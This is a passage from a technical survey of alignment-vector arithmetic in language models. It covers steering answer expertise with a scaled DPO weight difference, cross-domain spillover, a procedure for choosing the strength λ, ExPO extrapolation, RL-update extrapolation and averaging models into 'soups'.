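The invented question above suggests another reason. Its generic answer is the most likely one only when λ is between −0.8 and −0.5. For another question the range might be −0.5 to −0.2, and then no single λ would suit both. The training pairs probably make these ranges narrow. DPO raises the generic answer's probability in pairs with a refusal and lowers it in pairs with the expert answer, so the two effects partly cancel. The vector therefore mostly separates expert answers from refusals, and generic answers are the most likely only in a narrow range of λ between the two.

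A team that needs generic answers could train on pairs that rank them above both alternatives, so that a positive λ would move the model directly towards generic answers. Shahriar and colleagues did not test this.

### Spillover into other domains

The medical vector affected financial and legal questions almost as much as medical ones. The table shows the share of questions in each domain for which avoidance was the most likely answer, at the most negative strength reported for each vector. The last two columns show how often the model gave a higher likelihood to the safer or the more helpful answer in pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF.

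| Vector | Medical avoidance | Financial avoidance | Legal avoidance | Safe answer | Helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Medical, λ = −1.2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Financial, λ = −1.4 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Legal, λ = −1.4 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Subtracting the medical vector to stop a model from giving medical advice would also stop most of its financial and legal advice. The financial and legal vectors affected the other domains less, but still changed a substantial share of the answers there. Adding vectors had equally broad effects. At λ = 0.5, the medical vector raised the expert share to 100% in both of the other domains, which was higher than the share on financial questions with the financial vector at λ = 0.3.

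Vectors from other domains produced generic answers more reliably than the domain's own vector. The legal vector at −0.7 gave generic answers the highest likelihood on 57% of medical and 56% of financial questions, compared with 44% and 42% for those domains' own vectors at their generic settings. For legal questions, the financial vector at −1.4 reached 52%, compared with 39% for the legal vector. These vectors seem to mostly capture a general tendency to answer fully or hold back, with a smaller part specific to the subject. This may be because the three datasets used the same instructions for the three levels, changing only the domain name.

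The effect on general behaviour was smaller. With the medical vector, the safety score stayed within a point of its original value. The helpfulness score rose by 6 points at λ = 0.5 and fell by 11 at λ = −1.2. The fall is consistent with the model refusing more.

Only the medical vector kept the safety score within ±1 point, the range Shahriar and colleagues give when they conclude that the edits cause no regression in safety. The legal vector cut the score from 0.58 to 0.49 at λ = −1.4, and to 0.53 even at λ = 0.3. The version of the paper posted in 2024 reports the same scores but gives the ranges as ±12 points for safety and ±18 for helpfulness. The safety test is also not very sensitive here, because the unedited model's 0.58 is close to the 0.50 expected from random choice. Neither version reports a test of general knowledge or reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether strong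 edits damage those.

### Likelihoods and generated answers

A model can give one reference answer a higher likelihood than another without ever writing anything like it, so Shahriar and colleagues also had the edited models answer questions and used GPT-4 to sort the answers into the three levels.

| Domain | λ | Expert | Generic | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
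| Medical | 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Medical | −0.7 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Medical | −1.2 | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Financial | 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Financial | 0 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Financial | −0.4 | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| Financial | −1.4 | 0% | 15% | 85% |
| Legal | 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Legal | 0 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Legal | −0.7 | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| Legal | −1.4 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that GPT-4 judged about 20 answers at each setting. If 12 of 20 answers are generic, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The rise in medical expert answers from 90% to 100% may be a difference of only two answers.

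The sample is still large enough to show that refusals become common at strongly negative λ and that the two measures can give different results. At λ = −0.7, the expert answer had the highest likelihood on 26% of medical questions, but the model wrote no expert answers. If it wrote them 26% of the time, only about one in 400 samples of 20 answers would contain none. Likelihoods take little compute and help find promising strengths, but they don't predict the mix of answers users would receive. Someone who set λ to −0.7 to get generic medical answers would see the model refuse roughly two in five questions.

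GPT-4 judged how expert an answer appeared, not whether it was correct. In one example from the 2024 version, the model at λ = 0 gave the accountant with migraines ordinary suggestions about exercise and pain relievers. The expert version recommended blood pressure measurements, a heart test and an MRI scan, then listed "laser surgery or brain implants" among the treatment options. The correctness ratings of 8.6 to 9.7 covered Claude's reference answers, so they don't measure whether generated answers like this one are correct.

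Researchers who study activation steering have run into the same problem. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) proposes testing both the text a model generates in realistic contexts and the likelihoods it assigns to text, with steering towards and away from the target behaviour. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* notes that one popular steering method was less effective under that evaluation than earlier reports had suggested.

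### Evidence from other models and traits

Shahriar and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from Alibaba. They report the following highest shares for each level, again based on likelihoods.

| Level | Medical | Financial | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Generic | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Avoidance | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The strengths printed beside these results appear to have their rows and columns swapped, since as labelled they would mean that subtracting the legal vector at full strength or more produced legal expertise. The shares suggest that the broad pattern carries over to another model. Generic answers made up a slightly larger share than with Mistral in two domains, but still not a clear majority. The paper gives no scores for the unedited Qwen model, so readers cannot tell how much the positive strengths added.

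Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) ran a larger test of gradual control in *Personality Vector*, adjusting the five standard personality traits of psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on dialogues that showed a high or a low level of each trait, which gave ten vectors. The vectors come from ordinary training on example dialogues instead of preference pairs, but the arithmetic is the same.

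They added each vector at 20 strengths, from 0.1 to 2.0, and interviewed the resulting 200 models with the 44 items of a personality questionnaire. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5. To check its scores, ten people rated a sample of 400 replies, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with GPT-4o's. The trait scores had a correlation above 0.9 with the strength, λ, and kept changing at strengths above 1. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. Performance on AlpacaEval, an automated test of how well a model follows instructions, stayed about the same at all strengths.

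This is better evidence for gradual control than the MEAV results, because it comes from generated text and covers many more strengths. The correlation shows that the trait moves consistently with λ, but equal steps in λ may not produce equal steps in behaviour. The unedited model already scored 4.24 for openness, so the scale left little room for an increase.

Sun and colleagues covered the full range of each trait by adding one vector for the high level and another for the low. Subtracting a vector was much less successful. Subtracting the high-agreeableness vector lowered the agreeableness score from 4.24 to 2.60, as intended. Subtracting the low-agreeableness vector should have raised the score but lowered it to 3.60. Subtracting either vector lowered the score for all five traits. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting the low vectors raised the scores, but this contradicts their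 own figures.

The edited models also began to answer with disclaimers that they were AIs without feelings. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the conversational style that all ten vectors share, which subtraction removes along with the trait. The low scores may therefore reflect a model that no longer answers personality interviews in character.

The same side effect would be hard to notice in MEAV. If a model declines medical questions after subtraction, the subtraction may have reversed its preference for expertise or weakened its ability to give a useful answer. A test that the model should still pass at a negative λ, such as answering simple factual questions, would help to distinguish the two.

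The effects of adding and subtracting a vector can also differ in size. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) tested weight vectors in models that control robots. Subtracting the vector for one task from a model reduced success at that task to 0%, while a control task stayed at 100%. Adding the same vector to the same model left success at 50%, with the control at 90%. Results at λ = 0.5 are therefore a poor guide to results at λ = −0.5.

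### A procedure for choosing λ

No formula gives the best strength in advance, so for now engineers have to find it by experiment. Liang and colleagues saw the scores of generated answers change fairly smoothly between λ = −1 and λ = 1, but they describe the choice of λ as an open problem. The studies above and the work on activation steering suggest the following procedure.

1. Define the target behaviour and decide how much loss elsewhere is acceptable. *Your LLM, Your Style*, for instance, limits how many answers may be unreadable or repetitive before it compares strengths. Setting the limits first makes it harder to excuse a bad side effect because the target score looks good.

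2. Divide the test prompts into a tuning set and a final set, neither of which overlaps with the training data. An engineer who tries 20 strengths and reports the best score on the same prompts will tend to overstate the effect, since some of that lead is luck. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering models away from flattery, chose its strengths on one half of the questions and fixed them before testing on the other. It also kept reordered versions of the same question in the same half.

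3. Build models at λ = 0 and at regular steps in the direction of interest, and have them all answer the same tuning prompts. With about 400 answers per strength, a measured share is accurate to within roughly 5 percentage points, compared with about 20 points for the sample sizes in MEAV. It is worth testing every step, because the effect may not grow steadily. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that intermediate strengths made one behaviour worse before higher ones produced a stable change. That was activation steering, but a sweep of weight edits would reveal the same pattern if it occurred.

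4. Score the generated answers for the target behaviour, and have people check some of the scores. If the behaviour has levels, report the share of answers at each level as well as the average. Where accuracy matters, as with medical advice, score correctness separately.

5. Measure what should stay the same. This includes answer length, refusals of harmless questions, and general ability on a standard knowledge or reasoning test. To find spillover, engineers can test neighbouring domains and behaviours with no obvious connection to the target. *SteeringSafety* (2025) checks, for example, whether steering a model to make up fewer facts also changes how much it flatters users or how it judges moral questions.

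6. Starting from zero, increase the strength until one of these unrelated measures falls by more than the agreed limit, and go back to the last strength that passed. The limit has to be larger than the random variation between samples, or the search will stop too early. Within the range that passes, choose the strength with the best target score. If several are about equal, the smallest is the safest choice because it changes the model least.

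7. Test the chosen strength once on the final prompts, alongside the unedited model and a random vector of the same length. If it misses the target there, or no strength met the limits in the first place, the engineer needs a better vector, for example from training pairs that isolate the preference more cleanly.

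## Why scaling the vector works, and how far it can go

Engineers can search for a good λ because a model's behaviour usually changes gradually with λ. There is a mathematical reason to expect the change to be roughly linear for small steps, and the same reasoning implies that this pattern will fail at some larger λ. Researchers can't use it to calculate where that happens for a particular model, so most of what they know about values above 1 comes from trying them.

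### The first-order argument

Let f be any measure of behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the log-probability of a polite answer, and let v be the alignment vector. A Taylor expansion around the base model gives

f(θ_base + λv) = f(θ_base) + λ(∇f · v) + ½λ²(vᵀHv) + …

The gradient ∇f lists how fast f rises as each weight increases. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of v and adding the products gives the slope of f along v. The Hessian H is a matrix that lists how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight increases, so vᵀHv measures how sharply f curves along v.

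When λ is small, f changes almost in proportion to λ, because λ² is much smaller than λ. The error in this straight-line estimate grows with λ², so doubling λ doubles the predicted change but roughly quadruples the error. Suppose that f changes by exactly 0.4λ − 0.05λ².

| λ | Straight-line estimate | Actual change in f |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
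| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3.20 | 0.00 |

The effect peaks at λ = 4 and falls to zero by λ = 8. The second-order term has the same sign on both sides of zero, so subtracting the vector changes f by 0.45, while adding it changes f by only 0.35. This is one reason adding and subtracting the same vector can have effects of different sizes.

Side effects can grow at a different rate from the intended change. If the base model is already near its best at some unrelated skill, the slope for that skill is close to zero and mainly the λ² term remains. A small edit then does almost no damage, but each doubling of λ roughly quadruples the damage. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) derive a similar rule for a model's predictions in *OPDArena*. They show that near the base model, the divergence between the old and new token probabilities grows with the square of the step. As λ rises, the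 damage from an edit can therefore grow to match its benefit.

Transformers multiply activations by weights in layer after layer, so it is not obvious that the second-order terms should be small. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, measured them during reinforcement learning. If a layer computes y = Wx, and both its weights and its input change in proportion to the number of training steps t, then

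y = W₀x₀ + (ΔW x₀ + W₀ Δx)t + ΔW Δx t²

In a representative layer, the t² term was negligible. Most of the change in y came from W₀Δx, so the layer was mainly passing on small changes that had built up in earlier layers. If every logit changed exactly linearly in t, scaling the vector would be the same as mixing the two models' logits.

An expansion around the base model is of little help above λ = 1, because the step is already longer than the one training took. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, start from the aligned model instead. Writing Ω for how well a model satisfies people's preferences, they use

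Ω(θ_aligned + αv) ≈ Ω(θ_aligned) + α(∇Ω(θ_aligned) · v)

A small extra step helps if Ω is still rising along the vector when training ends. They give two reasons why it often would be: the KL penalty holds the model close to the base, and the training signal is noisy because it reaches the weights only through labels or scores on sampled text. In the toy example, a training run that ended at λ = 1 would have stopped at 0.35 out of a possible 0.80.

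### Averaging models that share a start

Research on averaging networks gives another reason to expect working models at strengths between 0 and 1. Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low everywhere on the straight line between their weights. The usual measure is the loss barrier:

barrier = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of [L(θ(λ)) − (1 − λ)L(θ(0)) − λL(θ(1))]

L is the loss, which is low when a model predicts well. The formula compares the loss of each blended model with the same blend of the two original losses. If the original losses are 2.0 and 1.8, a loss of 1.9 for the halfway model means there is no barrier at that point, while a loss of 6 means there is a barrier of 4.1.

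Models trained from separate random starts usually have a high loss barrier between them, because their neurons are in unrelated orders. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model avoid this problem, and they start in a region where the loss is already low. Small changes tend to keep them there. If the loss is bowl-shaped along the line between two such models, the barrier cannot be above zero.

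Nobody can assume that shape for a network with billions of weights, so the evidence is experimental. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, cite earlier work on image networks, in which straight, low-loss paths often connected models trained from the same initial weights. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, use the same property outside language models. They fine-tuned two versions of one traffic model, one towards dangerous driving and the other towards realistic driving, and interpolate between them to control how dangerous the simulated traffic is when they test self-driving software.

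A low loss between two models does not guarantee a low loss beyond either of them. *Correctness vs Efficiency* describes two versions of a code model, one better at solving problems on the first attempt and the other better when given many attempts. Interpolating between them moved smoothly from one strength to the other, but extrapolating added only modest gains.

The loss is also an average over many predictions, so it can stay low while one skill gets worse. The first-order argument applies to every behaviour the vector affects, intended or not. If preference training made answers both more helpful and longer, a higher λ will tend to increase both helpfulness and length. Tangent-space training, which researchers use to combine preferences, makes the model's response to weight changes closer to linear, but it does not separate wanted changes from unwanted ones.

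### ExPO: stepping past the aligned model

Zheng, Wang and colleagues call their method ExPO, short for model extrapolation. It was an early and extensive test of strengths above 1. They had noticed that a blend of a base model and an aligned model usually got a reward score between those of the two. An aligned model might therefore itself be a blend of its base and some better model, whose weights one could calculate by continuing along the line:

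θ_ExPO = θ_aligned + α(θ_aligned − θ_base)

This is the usual edit with λ = 1 + α.

The researchers tested the method on twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights, trained with DPO, repeated rounds of DPO, or RLHF. They could only use models whose developers had published the checkpoint from just before preference training, which ruled out Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen. For each model, they tried α from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, so λ never went above 1.5 in the main test. They had the model answer development prompts and kept the α with the highest average score from a separate reward model that had not been used to train any of the twelve. The search needs one 24-gigabyte GPU for a model with seven billion weights.

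The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a GPT-4 baseline. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. The judge tends to favour longer answers, so a second measure, the length-controlled win rate, adjusts for length. These six models include the largest and smallest length-controlled gains.

| Model | Win rate, λ = 1 | Win rate, ExPO | Length-controlled, λ = 1 | Length-controlled, ExPO |
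|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | 15.4% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 25.7% |
| InternLM2 7B | 20.5% | 28.1% | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 6.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 13.6% |
| InternLM2 20B | 36.1% | 46.2% | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, repeated DPO | 29.2% | 32.7% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 4.3% |

All twelve models improved on both measures, which is good evidence that preference training often stops before the best point along its own direction. The average gain in win rate fell from 4.4 points to 2.1 after adjusting for length, so about half of the apparent improvement was associated with longer answers. For InternLM2 20B, the gain fell from 10.1 points to 2.4.

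Every model's score also rose on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, but seven of the twelve gained less than 0.1. The average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose slightly overall, so extrapolation at these moderate strengths did not visibly harm general ability.

### Less training, more extrapolation

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether extrapolation could replace some of the preference data. They ran DPO on the same base model, Zephyr 7B SFT, with different shares of 61,000 preference pairs, then extrapolated each result. The base model had a length-controlled win rate of 8.7%.

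| Share of the data | λ = 1 | Extrapolated | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 5.8 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 8.4 |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 2.0 |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 2.8 |

After extrapolation, a model trained on a fifth of the data beat an ordinary model trained on all of it by 4 points. When the fully trained model was also extrapolated, the lead was 1.1 points. Extrapolation used about 1,000 extra prompts to choose α. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers trained the ordinary models on those extra examples too, but they still did much worse.

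Zheng and colleagues suspect that answer length explains the small gain for the model trained on 40% of the data. In the training data, preferred answers averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277, so a model can learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. For the 40% model, even a very small α made answers much longer without a lasting improvement in reward. Across the models, the best rewards usually came at around 500 to 600 tokens. Length cannot be the full explanation, because the fully trained model was trained on even more of the same data and gained more than the 40% model did.

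Another experiment supports the idea that heavy training makes a vector less suitable for extrapolation. The researchers kept the 20% dataset but raised the learning rate or trained for more passes. The resulting models had higher rewards before extrapolation but lower peak rewards after it, and their answers became longer at small values of α. An engineer who plans to use a strength above 1 may therefore get a better result by stopping training early. Saving several checkpoints and comparing them is worthwhile, because the evidence comes from one base model and one dataset.

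### Reinforcement-learning updates

Much of the 2026 work on extrapolation uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's final answer is correct. This training doesn't use preference pairs, but the arithmetic on the weights is the same.

Wang and colleagues found that this training moves weights along unusually straight paths. They fitted a straight line to each weight's values over the course of training and calculated R², the share of the variation the line explains. R² clustered near 0.8, compared with around 0.4 when they fine-tuned the same base model on example answers. Straightness matters for extrapolation because the vector depends only on the weights at the start and end of training. If the path bends, the vector's direction differs from the direction in which the weights were moving when training stopped.

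The researchers attribute this to noise in the reward. A good reasoning step gets a low reward if a later mistake spoils the answer, and a bad step gets a high one if the model recovers. Over many updates, these errors largely cancel and leave a steady drift towards patterns that often succeed. To test this explanation, the researchers added noise to supervised training. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell when they added too much. Noise seems to account for part of the difference between the two kinds of training.

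Wang and colleagues then used the vector from the first 300 steps of a reinforcement-learning run to predict later models. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose as they extrapolated further, peaked at about the equivalent of step 900, and then fell. If the step-300 model counts as the aligned model, the peak is at λ = 3. They attribute the fall to errors in the estimated direction. For example, if a weight's lasting trend is 0.010 per 300 steps but the measured change is 0.012, the error grows from 0.002 at λ = 1 to 0.006 at λ = 3.

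The peak at λ = 3 is not directly comparable with ExPO's limit of 1.5, because λ scales vectors taken from different stages of training. Wang and colleagues took their vector from early in a long run, so it was short compared with the distance the full run would cover, while ExPO mostly started from finished models. A usable range of λ therefore applies to another vector only if both come from a similar amount of training.

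Periodically correcting the direction allows longer extrapolation. In one schedule, Wang and colleagues alternated 20 steps of real training with 100 extrapolated steps. The model passed 38% accuracy on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, whereas ordinary training needed 1,100.

Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of update by training five pretrained Qwen models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on mathematics problems. They trained one version of each model to imitate worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. They tested both versions on mathematics and on seven general benchmarks. The table shows the changes in accuracy at λ = 1 for two of the models.

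| Model | Training | Mathematics (points) | General benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Worked solutions | +9.8 | −4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement | +6.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Worked solutions | +16.0 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement | +14.1 | +0.8 |

The researchers then tested nine values of the strength λ from 0 to 2, looking for ones that beat λ = 1 on both mathematics and the general benchmarks. For supervised updates, which came from training on worked solutions, these values were all below 1. For reinforcement-learning updates, they were above 1, and general accuracy stayed near the base model's level even at those strengths. As λ rose, general accuracy fell faster with the supervised updates than with the reinforcement-learning ones.

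Measurements of token probabilities suggest why. In Qwen3-8B, supervised training on worked solutions changed predictions on mathematics twice as much as reinforcement learning did, but changed predictions on the general benchmarks about 13 times as much. Supervised training therefore has a much larger side effect at λ = 1, and the square rule would make that effect about four times larger at λ = 2.

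DPO has features of both methods. It usually learns from a fixed set of answers, as supervised training does, but it also penalises departures from the base model. Xu and colleagues did not test DPO, and they point out that learning rates and the length of training can also change the best strengths, so the ExPO results are a better guide than theirs for a DPO vector.

### Extrapolating between fast and correct code

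*Correctness vs Efficiency* tests extrapolation on a trade-off. The researchers started from one instruction-tuned model and trained code models on competitive programming, using rewards that differed only in strictness. The loosest reward required a program to pass only tests with small inputs, which a slow program can do. The strictest required it to pass every test.

Subtracting the loose model's weights from the strict model's gives a vector similar to a contrastive alignment vector. The researchers place models on a scale where 0 is the loose model and 1 is the strict one. Position 1.5 is past the strict model by half the distance between the two, and −0.5 is past the loose model by the same amount.

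On hard problems, increasing the vector's scale from 0 to 1 reduced the number of programs that ran out of time or memory but increased the number with wrong answers, so the share of problems solved barely changed. In a 32-billion-weight model that could run Python while working, both trends continued in a straight line from −0.5 to 1.5, and the share solved again stayed nearly constant. Scales between 0 and 1 reproduced results that would otherwise have taken several training runs, and scales outside that range gave a balance between the two kinds of failure that no training run had reached.

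At position 2, the extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on average (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27), measured on 141 problems that both models solved. When the strict model's program took more than a second, the average speedup was 1.30 times.

At extreme positions, the model more often reached its token limit before finishing an answer, so the checking software found no valid program and the share of problems solved fell. The trade-off between slow and wrong programs was still visible among the answers it did complete.

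### Damage to skills that the reward ignores

A model's target score can hold steady while its scores on other measures fall. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the company Gnani.AI with an unreleased model for English and Indian languages. The model was trained with reinforcement learning, using a second model's judgments of how helpful its answers were as the reward. Its scores rose by 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on a knowledge benchmark.

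The same training lowered scores on four extractive question answering benchmarks, in which the model has to copy a short answer out of a passage, by 24 to 38 points. The right words still appeared about as often, but the model now put them in a sentence, which added a median of 9 to 17 tokens, and the scoring formula penalises extra words.

The company tried three repairs. Distillation trained the damaged model to match the token probabilities of its parent, the model from before the judge training. The other two repairs used only the weights. One averaged the parent and the damaged model equally (λ = 0.5), and the other extrapolated beyond the damaged model. The table shows how much of each loss the repairs recovered. A negative number means the loss grew.

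| Benchmark | Loss (points) | Distillation | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD, English | 38.3 | 75% | 66% | −61% |
| XQuAD, Indian languages | 32.8 | 90% | 32% | −25% |
| IndicQA | 24.5 | 74% | 21% | −24% |
| XorQA, Indian languages | 24.5 | 99% | 46% | −35% |
| Average | | 84% | 41% | −36% |

Extrapolation made every score worse, as expected from the first-order argument. The judge training had pushed the model towards full sentences, and a higher λ pushed it further.

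If these scores changed linearly with λ, the halfway model in the interpolation column would recover exactly 50% of every loss. The average of 41% is fairly close, but individual results range from 21% to 66%, so a single λ can affect similar tasks quite differently, even between 0 and 1. These results come from one branch of one model in a company report, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. The risk of such losses applies more widely, because a preference dataset or reward model never covers everything that users need.

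### What makes the usable range wide or narrow

Whether scaling the vector works depends most on how the two models are related. Zheng and colleagues tried ExPO, with α from 0.1 to 0.5, on four pairs that did not consist of a base model and its preference-trained successor.

| Pair | Result of extrapolation |
|---|---|
| Pretrained Mistral 7B and an instruction-tuned version | Lower reward |
| Two instruction-tuned Mistral models with different pretrained bases | Collapse |
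| Two instruction-tuned OpenChat models with the same pretrained base | No benefit |
| Two releases of Gemma 7B with RLHF | No benefit |

The collapse is consistent with the two models needing a shared starting point. Mistral's instruction-tuned model was trained from the pretrained one, but instruction tuning teaches a model to follow examples and does not directly aim for answers that people prefer. For the last two pairs, the researchers suggest that neither model was trained from the other. Quality might then peak somewhere on the line between their weights, so going past the better model would reduce quality.

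The strict and loose code models were not continuations of each other either, yet extrapolating between them worked. Their developers used the same starting weights and training tasks and changed only the reward. Successive releases of a commercial or community model, by contrast, may differ in data, training method and length of training all at once. A pair of models is therefore a good candidate for extrapolation if one was made by further preference training of the other, or if both started from the same weights and their developers deliberately changed only one thing in training.

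Larger models may tolerate longer steps, but the evidence is mixed. In the code experiments, a 7-billion-weight model had a narrower stable range than the 32-billion-weight one, and most of the smaller model's answers were invalid below position −1. But the two models came from different developers and had different instruction tuning, so size may not be the cause. In the ExPO results, the gains for the Tülu 2 family rose with size, from 1.5 points at 7 billion weights to 2.1 at 13 billion and 4.5 at 70 billion, but in the InternLM2 family the middle-sized model gained most.

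The usable range of λ can also vary between uses of the same model. The 32-billion-weight code model extrapolated most cleanly as an agent with access to files and a terminal. When it had to write programs by reasoning without tools, the results were more scattered and broke down sooner. An engineer who finds a safe λ in a chat interface should test it again before using the same weights in an agent.

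Breakdown often shows in the form of the answers. If answers get longer at higher strengths while the target score stays flat, the vector is probably amplifying a habit instead of the preference. At a more serious stage, the model can no longer finish its task, and a larger share of answers hit the token limit or fail a format check. Engineers can track answer length and these failures automatically on every test prompt.

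Average accuracy is less sensitive, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Along the scale from loose to strict code models, including the extrapolated positions, 24% of the hard problems were solvable at every position and 29% at none. The remaining 47% were solvable at some positions but not others, and which ones were solvable changed even where the overall share solved was almost constant. Comparing the models question by question would reveal such changes, which matter to anyone who relies on the original model's ability to answer particular questions.

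## Combining several preferences in one model

Most models have to satisfy several preferences at once, such as giving helpful answers, refusing dangerous requests and keeping replies short. If engineers make one alignment vector per preference from the same base model, they can add them all:

θ = θ_base + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₙvₙ

Each preference has its own vector v and its own strength λ. After n training runs, one for each preference, engineers can try any mixture of the preferences without training again. But the vectors affect each other, so strengths that work separately may not work together.

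### How vectors interfere

Suppose a model has two weights. Adding the vector a = (1, 0) to them makes its medical answers more detailed, and adding b = (0.6, 0.8) does the same for its legal answers. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Suppose also that the answers in each field become more detailed the further the weights move along that field's vector, a distance equal to the dot product of the edit and the vector.

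| Edit | Change in weights | Medical detail | Legal detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | +1 | +0.6 |
| a + b | (1.6, 0.8) | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| a − b | (0.4, −0.8) | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2.5a − 2.5b | (1, −2) | +1 | −1 |

Adding both vectors overshoots, but lowering both strengths to 0.625 would correct this and give +1 in each field. Raising medical detail while lowering legal detail is harder because the overlapping parts cancel, so the engineer needs strengths of 2.5 to get the full effect. The edit is then more than twice as long as either vector, and the linear approximation is less reliable. If the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, raising detail in both fields would be the harder task.

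Even perpendicular vectors can interfere. For two vectors, the second-order part of the Taylor expansion includes the term λ₁λ₂(v₁ᵀHv₂), which is zero if either strength is zero. For example, a network that multiplies its two weights outputs 1 when both weights are 1. Adding 1 to either weight alone raises the output to 2, but adding 1 to both raises it to 4, rather than the 3 that the separate increases would give. The angle between two vectors is a useful first check, but engineers have to test the combined model to see how they interact.

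### Comparing mixtures with a Pareto front

With several preferences, usually no single model is best. Suppose model X scores 6 for helpfulness and 4 for brevity, Y scores 4 and 6, and Z scores 4 and 4. Nobody would choose Z, because X is just as brief and more helpful. The choice between X and Y depends on how much someone values helpfulness relative to brevity.

A model is on the Pareto front if no other available model beats it on one preference while at least matching it on the rest. The front depends on which models are available, so a better training method can move it.

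### Averaging models trained on different rewards

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, started from an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B and used PPO to train one copy for each reward model. They then averaged the copies' weights:

θ_soup = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ

The coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. Each copy is the base model plus its own alignment vector, so θᵢ = θ_base + vᵢ. Substituting this gives

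θ_soup = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)θ_base + λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ = θ_base + λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ

A soup is therefore a sum of alignment vectors whose strengths must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. Each vector has a strength of 0.5 in an equal average of two models and 0.25 in an equal average of four. Without this constraint, engineers can add two vectors at full strength or use negative values.

Alignment vectors and soups seem algebraically closer than Shahriar and colleagues imply when they present adjustable strength as the main difference. Both methods need one trained model per preference, and dropping the constraint on a soup's mixing coefficients turns it into a general sum of alignment vectors.

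Instead of averaging, one can train on a weighted sum of the rewards, with a new run for every weighting. Rame and colleagues compared the two approaches on summarising, using one reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for retraining. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for retraining. Averaging came close to retraining in both cases and needed only two training runs to produce every mixture.

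They also ran a version of the loss-barrier test on the rewards, which requires an averaged model to score at least as well on each reward as the original models do on average. The condition held for summaries, image captions, image generation and simulated walking. Song and Zheng give a bound that helps to explain this. The halfway model's loss exceeds the mean of the two original losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples this bound.

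The theory behind rewarded soups covers users whose preferences can be written as a weighted sum of the rewards. It does not cover someone who would reject any unsafe answer, however helpful. Rame and colleagues found that averaging also helped with some measures that were not weighted sums, but they offer no guarantee for such cases.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, used averaging for preferences that conflict. They trained six versions of Tulu 7B, an instruction-tuned LLaMA model, on three pairs of opposites: answers for a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or thorough answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. Users can choose one preference from each pair, which gives eight combinations. For each combination, the researchers averaged the three matching models.

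The comparison with other methods used 50 prompts. An answer won if it beat the other answer on more of the user's three preferences than it lost. The table shows each method's average win rate against the others, excluding ties.

| Method | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged single-preference models | 55.2% | 55.3% |
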